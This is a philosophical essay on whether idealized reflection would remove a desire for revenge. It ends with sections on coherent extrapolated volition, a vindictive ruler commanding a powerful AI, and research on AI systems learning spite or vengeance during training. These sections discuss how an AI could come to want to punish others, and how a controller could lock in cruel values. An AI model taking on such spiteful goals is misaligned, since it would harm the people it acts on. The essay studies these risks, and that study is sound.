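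The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave another reason for doubt in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He held that we resent people for the ill will they show us, and would go on doing so even if we thought every action had earlier causes. The woman can accept that the abducted boy had little chance of becoming a better man and still resent the contempt he showed in ordering her brother's death. She would have more reason to stop if she learned that he had shown no contempt and gave the order only because someone holding his daughter hostage would have killed her if he refused.

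Brandt accepted that some desires would persist whatever facts a person considered, and his definition counts those desires as rational. A wish for revenge could therefore pass his test just by persisting. David Velleman also objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that a person can vividly represent the same fact in more than one way. The woman might picture ten years in the cell as an old man weeping alone, or as the man who ordered her brother's death finally having to answer for it. Both pictures can be accurate, but one may weaken her desire for revenge while the other strengthens it.

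### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), described a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk, partly because it would remind him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to want clear fluids instead. Railton defined what is good for a person as what that person would want their actual self to want if they had full information about themselves and their situation.

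The adviser may recommend something she wouldn't want for herself. Michael Smith illustrates this in *Internal Reasons* (1995) with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But his rational self would advise the furious player to leave the court, because he might hit his opponent if he got close.

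The woman's adviser would also take the woman's temper into account. She might still hate the commander as much as ever but want the woman to go home, because she foresees that guarding him would keep the woman brooding for years. Or she might have lost all interest in revenge but recommend a short punishment, because she knows the woman would never forgive herself for letting him go unpunished. So we can't tell from an adviser's recommendation whether the desire for revenge survived full information.

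Yudkowsky's version of idealization, as Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes it, also lets the person understand and control herself better. In its example, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but might give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations. The talk could persuade a person who cares about civilizations, but it would give someone who cares only about hurting the Capulets no reason to stop.

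In another of Arbital's examples, a man campaigns against green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. A printout of his emotions would show him how bitter he feels towards people who wear the shoes, and he would change his mind. Self-knowledge could similarly correct an avenger who believes she wants only justice, or only to warn others. An avenger who already knows she is bitter, and doesn't mind, would learn nothing from the printout.

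### Whether all rational people would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith defended a more demanding test. He thought that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and that fully rational people would all agree about what to do in any given situation. So if the woman still wanted revenge after learning everything, she would have to ask whether other fully rational people would want someone in her position to take it.

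This test could expose a desire that depends on treating her own suffering as more important than anyone else's. It might still allow loyalty to her family, because rational people might agree that every sister should avenge her brother. If rational people wouldn't agree about revenge at all, Smith's theory implies that nobody has a reason to take it or to refrain from it.

Smith hoped for agreement partly because moral argument has often produced it. The history of revenge provides little support for this hope, since outside powers often imposed the courts that replaced feuds.

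Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a character who would never agree, Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", who aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs or conflicting aims, and he reasons perfectly about how to get what he wants. Street holds that people's reasons follow from their own values and the facts, and she accepts that on this view Caligula has reason to torture people.

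Many readers take this as an objection to Street's view. A commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013) understands her as replying that we should separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. On this reading, torture would still be morally wrong and other people would have every reason to stop Caligula, but they couldn't show him that he had made a mistake. Arbital says much the same about a being that wants only to make paperclips. It makes no error when it ignores our moral arguments, although what it does isn't right.

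Caligula shows that full information and consistency can't by themselves rule out cruelty, but few people who want revenge resemble him. The woman also wants to go home and raise her children, and perhaps thinks of herself as a fair person, so facts and arguments can bring her desires into conflict. If she judges both that she must punish him and that she must not, and nothing else she cares about favours either judgement, idealizing her values may give no answer.

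### Wanting to want revenge

A person can also evaluate a desire by asking whether she wants to have it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that to value something is to want to want it, and that something is a value if we would all want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible.

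Some avengers are like Frankfurt's unwilling addict in that they are ashamed of their hatred and would take a pill to be rid of it. Others would refuse it. The woman, for example, may feel that if she no longer wanted the commander to suffer, she would have stopped loving her brother. She could be wrong about this, and if she met other bereaved sisters who had forgiven and still grieved, she might start to wish she could forgive too.

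This test removes desires that the person would rather not have, without directly correcting any belief about satisfaction, deterrence or free choice. Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a higher-order desire is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should prevail. The ashamed avenger may feel shame because a priest scolded her as a child, and want revenge because she loved the dead. Arbital leaves open much the same question about greater self-control, namely which parts of the self should control which others.

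### Whether its origin discredits the desire

The woman might also learn why people want revenge in the first place. Some philosophers think that this knowledge should weaken the desire. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want wrongdoers to suffer because this desire discouraged others from injuring their ancestors.
2. It would have discouraged them whether or not anyone deserves to suffer.
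3. If a person would have held a conviction whether or not it was true, the fact that it seems obvious to her is no evidence for it.
4. So she should become less confident that her enemy deserves to suffer, and her desire to punish him should weaken.

J. L. Mackie defended a version of this in *Morality and the Retributive Emotions* (1982) and in a companion paper, *Retributivism*. In *Retributivism*, he first looked for a justification of the idea that a wrong act in itself calls for punishment. Some people say that a criminal repays a debt by suffering. But if Jones owes Smith $10, throwing $10 away hurts Jones just as much as handing it to Smith, and only the second pays the debt. Others say that punishment removes an unfair advantage the criminal gained by breaking the rules. On this view, a businessman who broke the speed limit to reach a meeting and won a $100,000 contract should pay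 a $100,000 fine, while a $1 fine would be enough for someone who murdered a blind man to rob him of $1.

After rejecting these and several other justifications, Mackie explained why people have the conviction anyway. He thought, as McCullough and colleagues later did, that selection favoured resentment because it discourages injuries, whether or not the resentful person intends it to. Because neighbours benefit from resenting injuries on each other's behalf, he thought, resentment at injuries to oneself grew into indignation at wrongdoing in general. This account also fits the fact that people jointly resent theft but not commercial competition, though either can ruin someone, because conditions favour a shared convention of hostility towards only some harms.

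Joshua Greene made a similar argument in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). He thinks that people's judgements about what wrongdoers deserve come largely from emotions that evolved because they were useful, and that it would be a strange coincidence if these emotions also tracked an independent moral truth. In *Anger and Punishment*, Wiegman (2014) argued that widespread intuitions in favour of retribution are poor evidence for it. He quotes Derek Parfit, who believed that nobody could deserve to suffer but knew that some people whose moral judgement he trusted disagreed. Parfit said he would be "greatly relieved" if he could explain their mistake, and hoped that evolution might explain it.

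Nobody has established the first premise, since the urge to retaliate may have begun as a way of enforcing rules. Even if the urge did begin that way, the argument would hardly change, because enforcing a rule about who owns a goat doesn't require anyone to deserve suffering either. The second premise seems right too. An ancestor who mistook three raiders for two was in danger, which helps explain why people count correctly, whereas fury at raiders made her safer whether or not they deserved it.

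The third premise may discredit more than revenge. Mackie gives the same kind of explanation for gratitude, and he thinks that our concepts of good and bad contain the idea of returning benefit for benefit and harm for harm. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) applies this kind of reasoning to our values in general. The woman's love for her brother presumably has an evolutionary explanation at least as good as the one for her hatred of his killer. If an origin in natural selection were enough to discredit a desire, she would have to stop mourning him as well as wanting to avenge him. An argument against revenge alone needs another premise, such as Mackie's finding that every attempt to justify revenge fails.

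Even if all three premises are true, the last step depends on why she wants the commander to suffer. If she wants it because she believes he deserves it, she should want it less as she comes to doubt that he does. But she may simply want him to suffer for killing her brother, without thinking that this would be good or just. Explaining how she came to have that desire doesn't show that it is mistaken, because the desire itself can't be true or false. The argument is therefore stronger against retribution than against revenge.

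An example from Wiegman, similar to the staged films, suggests that the desire for revenge may depend little on a justification. An official secretly fakes a murderer's execution, and the murderer reforms completely and lives prosperously under another name. Wiegman expects many people to find this galling, no matter how convincing they find any theory of punishment.

In *The evolution of morality*, Levy compares moral emotions to colour vision. Our eyes might have been sensitive to ultraviolet light if evolution had taken another course, but knowing this doesn't make the colours we see any less vivid. Likewise, the woman could know exactly why people hate their enemies and go on hating hers. The comparison is imperfect because people sometimes talk themselves out of anger, but she can't choose to stop seeing the colour red.

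Doubting that he deserves to suffer could still affect what she does. While she believed he deserved punishment, letting him go would have been an injustice to her brother. Once she gives up that belief, letting him go only disappoints her, and she may decide going home to her children matters more.

### Keeping the desire because it protects

The same evolutionary history can also be a reason to keep the desire. Bloom says in *Choosing Violence* that a social creature with no inclination to strike back would be open to exploitation. Someone who learned this about her own anger and wanted to be safe would seem to have a reason to keep it.

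Whether a fully reflective person would keep a desire for revenge depends on how useful anger is to her now. *Are We Obligated to Our Instincts?* criticizes Morris Hoffman and Timothy Goldsmith for treating retributive punishment as an end in itself. It argues that people have no duty to act on their punitive urges just because those urges happened to evolve as a defense against aggressors, especially if a better social environment could leave little need for deterrence. The legal scholar Walker Wilson goes further and argues that moral outrage, though once adaptive, now leads to harmful policies, so retribution should no longer count as a legitimate aim of punishment. These objections are strongest where there are police. A herder who lives far from any court still needs her anger to deter aggressors, though a woman whose last enemy is helpless may not.

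Suppose the herder reflects on her desire for revenge and keeps it only because it makes raids less likely. A raider then misreads her and takes her goods. If she reconsiders the desire before setting out to take revenge, it can no longer save those goods, so she would do best to give it up. A raider who foresaw this second review would have no reason to fear her revenge.

Courts have a similar problem. Wiegman suggests that to deter planned crimes, a society should convince would-be criminals that it punishes people because they are guilty, whether or not the punishment does any good. Otherwise an offender could arrange for society to gain more by letting him off than by punishing him. Wiegman cites a man who offered $19 million for leniency before he was sentenced for a Ponzi scheme. A judge who considered only future benefits might have accepted the offer.

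The herder's second review has a different result if she counts revenge itself among the things she wants. The raider's suffering is worth more to her than what she would lose by striking him. If she dropped the desire, she would lose something she now cares about, much as a mother would if she took a drug to stop caring about a difficult son. So she has reason to drop the desire if she judges it only by her wish for safety, but reason to keep it if she judges it by everything she wants at the time.

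It seems possible to keep wanting something for its own sake while knowing that the desire is also useful. Someone may look for friends because loneliness is bad for her health, come to care about them, and then stay loyal when one falls ill and becomes a burden. Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) gives the example of Juan, who helps his wife because he loves her, though he also thinks the world is better if people can love each other in this way. He would try to change if he found that living like this did more harm than good, but he doesn't think about that each time she needs him.

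A herder could be vengeful in the same way. She wants raiders to suffer, and she occasionally asks whether she is better off wanting this. Whether her vengefulness protects her depends on when she asks. If she asks once a year and can track down a raider in a week, she will usually take revenge before she reconsiders. But if she can reconsider on the night of the raid, she may let the raider go. Anger helps protect her because angry people seldom stop to reconsider. An idealized person has unlimited time to reflect, so she can always reconsider between the wrong and the revenge.

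The herder could avoid the problem by wanting revenge whether or not the desire protects her. Raiders then couldn't hope that she would later change her mind. But she would also keep punishing a raider long after he and everyone like him had become harmless. Her desire would be less destructive if it had limits that an offender couldn't exploit, such as an exception for anyone paralysed by a stroke.

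### Whether anger should look forward

Martha Nussbaum thinks reflection should lead people to give up payback. In *Transitional Anger* (2015), she argues that anger is irrational, sometimes because it involves "futile magical thinking" and sometimes because it involves defective values. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she explains that a victim may imagine that the offender's suffering will restore what was lost, which it can't do. Or the victim may mainly want to lower the offender's relative status. Revenge can achieve that, but Nussbaum thinks such a victim cares too much about status. In her view, a reasonable person soon turns to what can still be improved. Philosophy Now's *Anger and Forgiveness by Martha Nussbaum* reports that she would allow punishment to deter future wrongdoing, but not as payback.

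Full information would correct the magical belief that making a wrongdoer suffer undoes the wrong, but The Nation's *Would Politics Be Better Off Without Anger?* questions whether many angry people hold it. Few victims of racism think that making racists suffer would undo racism. Some want the wrongdoer to see what he has done, and according to the review, there is nothing incoherent in that. This description fits the participants in the experiment by Molnar and colleagues who chose a milder punishment because they could tell the offender what it was for.

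The woman may know that the commander's pain won't bring her brother back, not care how her status compares with his, and still want him to suffer. If Nussbaum called this a defective value too, she would be judging the woman by a standard the woman may not share. Idealization corrects a person only by the facts and her own values.

Nussbaum's alternative also faces the commitment problem. A state can reduce this problem by requiring its judges to impose fixed sentences, but the herder has nobody to make her carry out a threat.

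Agnes Callard reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose a man steals from you, then apologizes, returns what he took and promises never to do it again. You were angry because he stole from you and ought not to have. Both facts remain true after he apologizes, so if they were reasons to be angry before, they still are. Cohen and Chasman, the editors of *Boston Review*, write in their introduction to her essay that no apology or redress ever erases the original injury.

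If Callard is right, some of the changes idealization is meant to produce may not be improvements. The woman's anger may cool over the years just because people get used to things. On Callard's argument, she may then simply have stopped responding to a reason she still has, although we usually assume that a calmer person sees more clearly.

Bloom accepts that a wrong never goes away but doubts that this makes it rational to want vengeance many years later. Anger involves a desire as well as a judgement about the past, and the judgement can remain true after the desire stops making sense. He also suggests that humanity may have needed anger to develop morality but may need less of it now, just as a child who learned to count on her fingers can later count without them.

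In *What's Past Is Prologue*, Herman asks why a past wrong should still matter so much after a sincere effort to make amends. She is upset when she finds rot in her window frame, but the feeling fades once someone has repaired it. This is a good question to ask about a thief who has returned the money, but it has less force against the woman, because nobody can repair her brother's death.

In earlier work, Callard allowed that the offender's contrition could resolve anger. Rushing, in *Fitting Diminishment of Anger*, argues that anger can fade for good reason even if he never repents. She thinks that anger is a fitting response to a person's blameworthy act, and that compassion is a fitting response to what the act reveals about the life he has lived. If so, the woman could know everything about the commander, including what he deserves from her, and be equally justified in hating him and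 in pitying him, without being required to do either.

The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy takes a position between Nussbaum's and Callard's. He has some sympathy with vindictive people but doesn't trust them with the law. In *Two Cheers for Vindictiveness*, Murphy (2000) says it is normal to want to strike back at someone who has injured you, especially on purpose. He also denies that revenge is inherently self-defeating, because the victim wants to hurt the offender and will probably feel better for it. The experiments on how revenge feels give only weak support to the claim that she will feel better. But if she wants to hurt the offender and does, she gets what she wanted even if she feels no better.

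Murphy's first worry about the law is that when victims tell a court how a crime affected them, articulate and determined victims may obtain harsher sentences than others whose injuries were just as bad. He adds that a vengeful person sees the offender as wholly evil and overlooks the offender's capacity to think and behave morally. Full information could correct that mistake. The woman might learn that the commander was gentle with his own children and once spared a village against orders. To keep hating him, she would have to hate a more complicated man, which some people can do.

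### How the desire can affect the reflection

The woman's desire for revenge can also influence how she reflects. She may reread the witness statements about her brother's death every week and never open the file on the commander's childhood. If MacLachlan is right that a wider view weakens the wish for revenge, a woman who wanted to stay vengeful would have good reason to avoid taking one.

Requiring full information would make her open the file, but she would still have to decide which of its effects on her to trust. Arbital excludes arguments that "hack" a person's brain, and it leaves the distinction between valid arguments and manipulation to standards that the person herself would endorse. Suppose she expects an afternoon with the commander's mother to soften her. She might refuse to go, just as a peaceful man would refuse a drug that would make him violent, because each wants to keep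 caring about what they care about now. It is hard to justify calling his refusal integrity and hers evasion without first deciding that revenge is bad. A sister who had forgiven might likewise protect her forgiveness by refusing to listen to a recording of her brother's last hours.

Even if she took in everything, the order in which she learned it could affect whether she still wanted revenge. Suppose her desire for revenge has a strength of 10. Hearing the recording adds 5 if she still wants revenge, and learning the commander's life story subtracts 12. If the desire falls to zero, she loses it for good, and the recording then brings her only grief. If she hears the recording first, the desire rises to 15 and then falls to 3 when she learns his story, so she still wants revenge. If she learns his story first, the desire disappears before she hears the recording.

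David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raised related problems for the idea of a fully informed adviser. To know what different lives are like, the adviser has to experience them somehow. If she experiences them one after another, the earlier ones change how the later ones seem to her, but if she forgets each one before starting the next, she can't easily compare them.

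A theory of idealization could require a reflectively stable desire to survive in every order. In the example, neither the wish to punish the commander nor the wish to spare him would meet that requirement. The theory could instead specify one order, but its proponents would have to justify that choice, which would matter greatly to both the woman and the commander.

The choice of starting point raises the same difficulty. On Arbital's account, what is right for a person depends on extrapolating that person's mind at a particular moment. A pill that made someone want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because the standard comes from the mind they had before taking it. Before the war, the woman had no wish to hurt anyone. We should idealize the values she had at twenty if the war changed her as a pill might have, but the values she has at thirty if it taught her something about men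 like the commander that she had been too sheltered to know. She could describe those ten years either way, and which description seems true to her may depend on whether she still wants revenge.

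## The idealized values of a vindictive ruler

If a powerful AI acted on what the woman would want after ideal reflection, her wishes would matter to everyone. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an AI that would combine the extrapolated wishes of all humanity. But the people who control such an AI might have it serve one person, possibly a dictator.

Some people argue that the United States must build advanced AI before China does, because otherwise the future might follow Xi Jinping's values. In April 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to this kind of argument in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. (The title uses "CEV" loosely for one person's extrapolated volition.) Habryka guesses that if Putin no longer had to fight for power, could make himself wiser and could learn any fact he liked, he would create a world full of happy people.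 Habryka is comparing that world with an empty future, or with one that follows the values of an AI or an animal. He doesn't think that all minds come to share the same values, or that Putin's choices would be as good as a kinder person's.

### What unlimited power changes

Suppose the woman becomes a ruler of this kind while the commander is still in his cell. She has nobody left to deter, so she has no act-by-act reason to punish him. She has a policy-level reason only if the prospect of her ruling the world might have stopped him from having her brother killed, which is hard to believe.

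She also no longer gives up anything that matters by punishing him. Suppose she always valued his punishment at 1 for its own sake, and would have lost 4 by guarding him for years. She would have let him go and gone home to her children. If machines guard him and she loses only 0.001, she punishes him, although she wants it no more than before. A grudge too weak to affect an ordinary life could then determine how a man is treated for as long as she keeps him alive.

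Mercy also becomes easier, because she can give him a house by the sea without endangering anyone. If her desire for him to suffer has a strength of 1 and her pity for him has a strength of 1.5, she will spare him. Her choice depends on which desire is stronger, even if both are weak.

Habryka uses a similar argument about suffering that a ruler might cause by accident, as factory farms do now. Avoiding it would take so few resources that the ruler would only have to care about it very slightly. Habryka also doubts that creatures designed for a purpose would suffer at all, since the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mass of growing muscle with no mind. Neither argument helps the commander if the woman wants him to suffer, because a prisoner who felt nothing would be no use to her.

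### Cruelty as a way to keep power

Habryka thinks much of what looks like evil in a dictator is what keeps him in office. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off, crush his rivals and repress everyone else, whatever he would prefer. Putin probably enjoys admiration, but he can get it without making his admirers suffer. He also has friends and people he wishes well. Habryka adds that leaders reach the top mostly through competence, and that people tend to exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are.

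In the comments on the post, Thane Ruthenis replied that many people enjoy terrorizing others and get something from it that admiration can't give them. Another commenter argued that a ruler's competence is hard to separate from his character, since Stalin prevented coups by being paranoid. A third suspected that people who are ruthless for practical reasons often come to value ruthlessness itself. Similarly, a ruler who has punished traitors for 20 years to frighten others may have come to want revenge for its own sake, and he might still want it when he is safe.

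*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka that appeared on LessWrong in May 2026, argues that cruel people are more common among rulers than elsewhere, because people seeking power often have to choose between hurting someone and missing a chance to gain it. One reader answered that this favours people who are willing to hurt others, not people who enjoy it, just as having to run the bases doesn't mean that people who love running make the best baseball players. Another reader thought people who love running would have a slight advantage, because they would practise more. Even so, someone who hurts rivals when it gains him nothing has less effort left for winning, and people will be slower to trust him. Rising to power therefore seems to be better evidence of callousness than of a desire for suffering.

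### Real enemies and new victims

Habryka takes more seriously the worry that some rulers would torture their enemies forever, but he answers that the number of victims would be small. A ruler who hates a man called Bob can keep him on Earth and torture him there, along with thousands of other enemies, while far more people live well elsewhere. For the suffering to outweigh the good in such a future, the ruler would have to create new people to torture, such as trillions of copies of Bob. Habryka thinks this would require an unusual combination of a debatable position in decision theory and surprisingly sophisticated thinking about what Bob values, presumably because the copies' pain would hurt the original Bob only if he cared about them.

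The difference between these two kinds of punishment is undetectable when a ruler has only one prisoner, but it grows with her resources. Suppose two rulers can each support 10 billion people. The first punishes only her 1,000 enemies. The second always uses a thousandth of her resources to create and punish people, so she starts with 10 million victims. If both rulers' resources grow a billionfold, the first still has 1,000 victims, while the second has 10 million billion.

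An avenger wants to hurt the person who wronged her, so once nobody can wrong her any more, she can have no new targets for revenge. If Bob wronged her, a copy of him with all his memories would remember the crime, and people may disagree about whether the copy committed it. But someone created merely to look like Bob has done nothing to her, and torturing him would be closer to lashing out at whoever is nearest than to revenge.

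Kaj Sotala, another commenter on the post, thinks this picture of hatred is too intellectual, because someone obsessed with Bob doesn't consider decision theory or personal identity. Everything about Bob enrages such a person, and no amount of suffering is enough. When Bob's pain can't get any worse, making another Bob is the only thing that still feels like hurting him more. Habryka replied that this sounds like a compulsion, which most people wouldn't endorse if they thought about it. Sotala had also argued that rulers can give in to such compulsions once nobody can depose them, and that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared.

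Ruthenis questioned whether there would be so many happy people to weigh against the victims. A selfish ruler might keep a small court whose members lived and died at his whim, and store everything else to prolong his own life. There would then be few victims, but also few people living well. Habryka replied that nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe.

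One of Habryka's critics would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka thinks enough good lives could outweigh one person's torture. Someone who shares the critic's view would take little comfort in knowing that a ruler would punish only her real enemies, because she could keep each of them alive and in pain for millions of years.

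### A ruler who controls her own reflection

If hatred is only a compulsion, a reflective ruler might be glad to lose it. Sotala accepts this, but also describes a ruler who sees his hatred as part of himself. This ruler realizes that Bob would suffer less if the ruler stopped hating him. Because he is desperate for Bob to suffer, he arranges his reflection so that the hatred can't change. His refusal is like the woman's refusal to spend an afternoon with the commander's mother, except that he can make his permanent.

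*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* uses Hitler as an example. If he first gained perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, he might discover that the Jews hadn't caused the things he blamed on them, and drop his anti-Semitism in embarrassment. But if he first gained the power to modify his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent before he learned anything, because he worried that his values would drift.

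One reader objected that someone who hates a group only because he thinks it causes harm has no use for a permanent hatred, which would get in the way of his real aims. This is true, but Hitler could see it only if he already knew that his hatred depended on a factual belief. Another reader thought that locking in one's values would be strange, especially with a superintelligent adviser to warn against it. The essay's author replied that religious people might lock in their values to make sure they never lost their faith. He himself would want a safeguard so that if he ever came to favour a universe full of torture chambers, his mind would return to its present state and think again.

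A third reader pointed out that the 2004 proposal already allows for different results. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable, and this reader took that to mean the AI should consider every order in which the person might learn things and change. If Hitler ended up kind in some of them and murderous in others, the AI would have to decide how much weight to give each outcome, and the reader didn't think the paper had explained how.

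A ruler might also keep a wish to punish because he thinks punishment is just. Habryka expects that people who want sinners to burn in hell would change their minds if they knew everything about the world. Ruthenis replied that such a person's wish may no longer depend on believing that God wants it too. The pain of sinners may have become part of his idea of a just world, and he could lose his faith and still want that world. A commenter added that a ruler with so much power could conclude that he was now the god who decides who goes to hell.

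The ruler might also never reflect at all. Zach Stein-Perlman, also commenting on the post, thinks this is the most likely outcome if Putin had total power. People don't like changing their minds, and a dictator may ignore an AI that contradicts his convictions or implies that he is a bad man. Habryka answered that Putin understands the value of intelligence and might live for millennia, so he would have to make an effort to stay the same. But as another commenter noted, someone can become much more intelligent without questioning his values. He may even want to prevent them from changing, since any change would look like a loss by his present standards.

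Habryka was describing a ruler who has a powerful, faithful AI and avoids stupid mistakes, and he agrees that most futures in which Putin had such power would turn out worse than this. Stein-Perlman's objection therefore doesn't refute him, but it makes his conclusion less reassuring. The woman's enemies would benefit from what she would want after reflection only if she actually reflected, or if the AI followed those wishes instead of her orders.

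### How common such values are

The May essay calls people "CEV-monsters" if they would go on hurting others even when they were perfectly secure and had no strategic reason to. It gives a very rough guess that they make up between 5% and 50% of the population. One reader thought this range might be believable for people who would take revenge on particular enemies but otherwise create a good world, though he suspected even they were rarer. He thought fewer than 5% would want large-scale suffering after reflection. Another reader guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and that the risk might be 10% for someone who had gained absolute power. Habryka thought there was about a 3% chance that Putin actively wants people tortured, as opposed to hating particular enemies. None of these estimates is based on a measurement of what people want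 after reflection.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI could lead to large amounts of suffering, has looked at vengefulness as a form of spite. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. A vengeful agent wants to do this to those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm, while other spiteful agents target a particular group or everyone. An agent that punishes only to prevent further harm isn't spiteful. The researchers think people rarely want to harm others unconditionally, but that the desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere.

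Macé and colleagues are mainly concerned that AI systems could become vengeful in training. An AI might learn to want revenge because this makes its threats believable, or because it imitates people who retaliate when they gain nothing by it. They also suggest how an AI's desire to punish could become excessive. Suppose AIs in training learn to cooperate because each would stop cooperating forever after a single betrayal. If the threat works, nobody betrays anyone, so no AI does worse for threatening too harsh a punishment, which is also how Skyrms's unused threats survived.

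Something similar may explain why some people's desire for revenge has no obvious limit. Our ancestors could take only as much revenge as their strength and the danger of counter-attack allowed. A man who wanted his enemy to suffer forever could do no more to him than a man who would have been content with a beating and a burned hut, so natural selection may have barely favored one over the other. If this speculation is right, a desire that was fairly harmless in a herder could be terrible in a ruler with unlimited power.

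David Althaus, who studies the risks from malevolent and fanatical leaders, has some direct evidence of support for unlimited punishment. In a pilot survey, 22% of religious participants agreed at least tentatively that if hell didn't exist, "we should create hell in order to punish all the sinners". He didn't report how many people took part or how he recruited them. Agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences for participants, and some may only have meant to show loyalty to their religion's teachings. Others may have been thinking only of a few mass murderers.

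A larger cross-cultural survey kept more than 1,000 respondents after extensive filtering. About 16–19% of the Chinese respondents and 10–14% of the American ones consistently endorsed statements of this kind, including one about making deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. Since most people in China are atheists or agnostics, this result supports Ruthenis's suggestion that someone can want a hell without believing in God, so losing a religious belief might not remove the wish. But both surveys measured what people want now, before any corrections from idealization, and many of these respondents might change their minds after watching one person suffer for an hour.

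### Mercy between possible winners

Habryka originally asked in his post whether torturing copies of an enemy was sound decision theory when somebody else could have ended up in control of the universe. That possibility suggests a reason for mercy that should appeal even to people who want revenge for its own sake, since they don't want to be tortured either.

Suppose the woman and the commander are fighting for absolute power, and she has a probability *p* of winning. Revenge on him would be worth 6 to her, and she would lose 100 if he won and took revenge on her. She does better if both of them would be merciful than if both would take revenge when

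6*p* < 100(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* < 100/106, or about 94%.

So unless she is almost certain to win, she should prefer mercy on both sides, even if she cares nothing about him.

Once the ruler has won, her rival can't hurt her, so if she judges each act separately, she loses 6 by sparing him and gains nothing. Under Gauthier's later test, she could also break a promise of mercy, because keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Without the promise, she would still have won and then taken revenge. Under updateless decision theory, she still weighs the possibility of losing, so sparing him can be the right choice.

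The way a defeated rival would have treated her gives a vindictive ruler a reason to show him mercy only if he had a real chance of winning and would have treated her better, either because he predicted her mercy or because they both reasoned the same way. She also has to consider whether mercy would have encouraged people to commit crimes against her. But she and her rivals could agree to rule out unlimited punishment and still allow a fixed prison term for murder.

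The commander fought her for ten years and might have won. But nothing about him suggests that he would have spared her because he expected her to spare him, so this argument probably gives her no reason to spare him. Nor does it give her a reason to spare a clerk who once insulted her, since he never had any chance of ruling over her. To have a reason of this kind to spare the clerk, she would have to choose her policy as if she didn't yet know which of them would be powerful, and few people would agree to ignore that much of what they know.

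A commenter on Habryka's post warned against assuming that sufficiently intelligent people will always find a way to cooperate. How well a strategy does depends on the strategies others use, and a few belligerent rulers can make it much harder for the rest to form a peaceful coalition. Rivals may therefore achieve mutual mercy if enough of them are willing to return it. A ruler who knows that her rivals were unwilling to do so does not have this reason to be merciful.

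### When idealized people bargain

The May essay suggests that combining many people's extrapolated wishes may be safer than relying on one person's. Kind people would want good things for everyone, while selfish people might not object as long as the AI left them alone. But a few people who want others to suffer could get far more than their share of influence, depending on how the AI combines the wishes.

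*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* examines a proposal in which each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain over what the AI should do and then vote. They have to act as if the AI will choose by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the AI won't hold one. Without this rule, a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

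Suppose 1% of the delegates represent fanatics who want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible, and everyone else is a heretic. The worst punishment the AI can devise would do 1,000,000 units of harm to each heretic. The heretics' delegates have to treat the fanatics' votes as a 1% chance of this, which is an average loss of 10,000 units, so they would rather accept any certain punishment below that. If the fanatics prefer a certain punishment of 8,000 to a 1% chance of the worst one, both sides vote for it, even though 99% of the people represented wanted nobody punished.

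If the AI could devise something ten times worse, the heretics' delegates would accept up to 100,000. People therefore gain influence by wanting to do more harm. In one of the post's examples, two campaigners, Todd and Jeff, say they oppose animal suffering. Todd means it, but Jeff really wants people to have the correct morality, and when he learns that most people would still eat meat after reflection, he wants them punished. Jeff's delegate can extract much larger concessions than Todd's. A hateful person who is willing to trade could also give up his demand for punishment for extra resources, and the more harm he had wanted to do, the more he would get.

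The fanatics would vote for the worst punishment even if nobody offered them anything, because they want it, so they aren't making threats in the usual sense. Refusing to bargain can discourage a blackmailer, but it wouldn't change what the fanatics want.

One reader objected that if there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be for a person, the worst punishment might be hardly worse than the lesser one, so the heretics would have little reason to accept the deal. The post's author replied that a very capable AI could always think of something far worse than the lesser punishment, perhaps something its victims couldn't comprehend. The delegates represent idealized people, who might no longer want to punish heretics, but the author thinks that one remaining fanatic in a hundred, or even in a thousand, would be enough to matter.

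Under the post's proposal, the AI would ignore any wish about a person unless the wish expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI counting it. This would stop fanatics from getting heretics tortured, because the heretics wouldn't approve. But the AI would also ignore the woman's wish to punish the commander unless he would approve of counting it, even if she wanted only to jail him for a fixed term and then release him.
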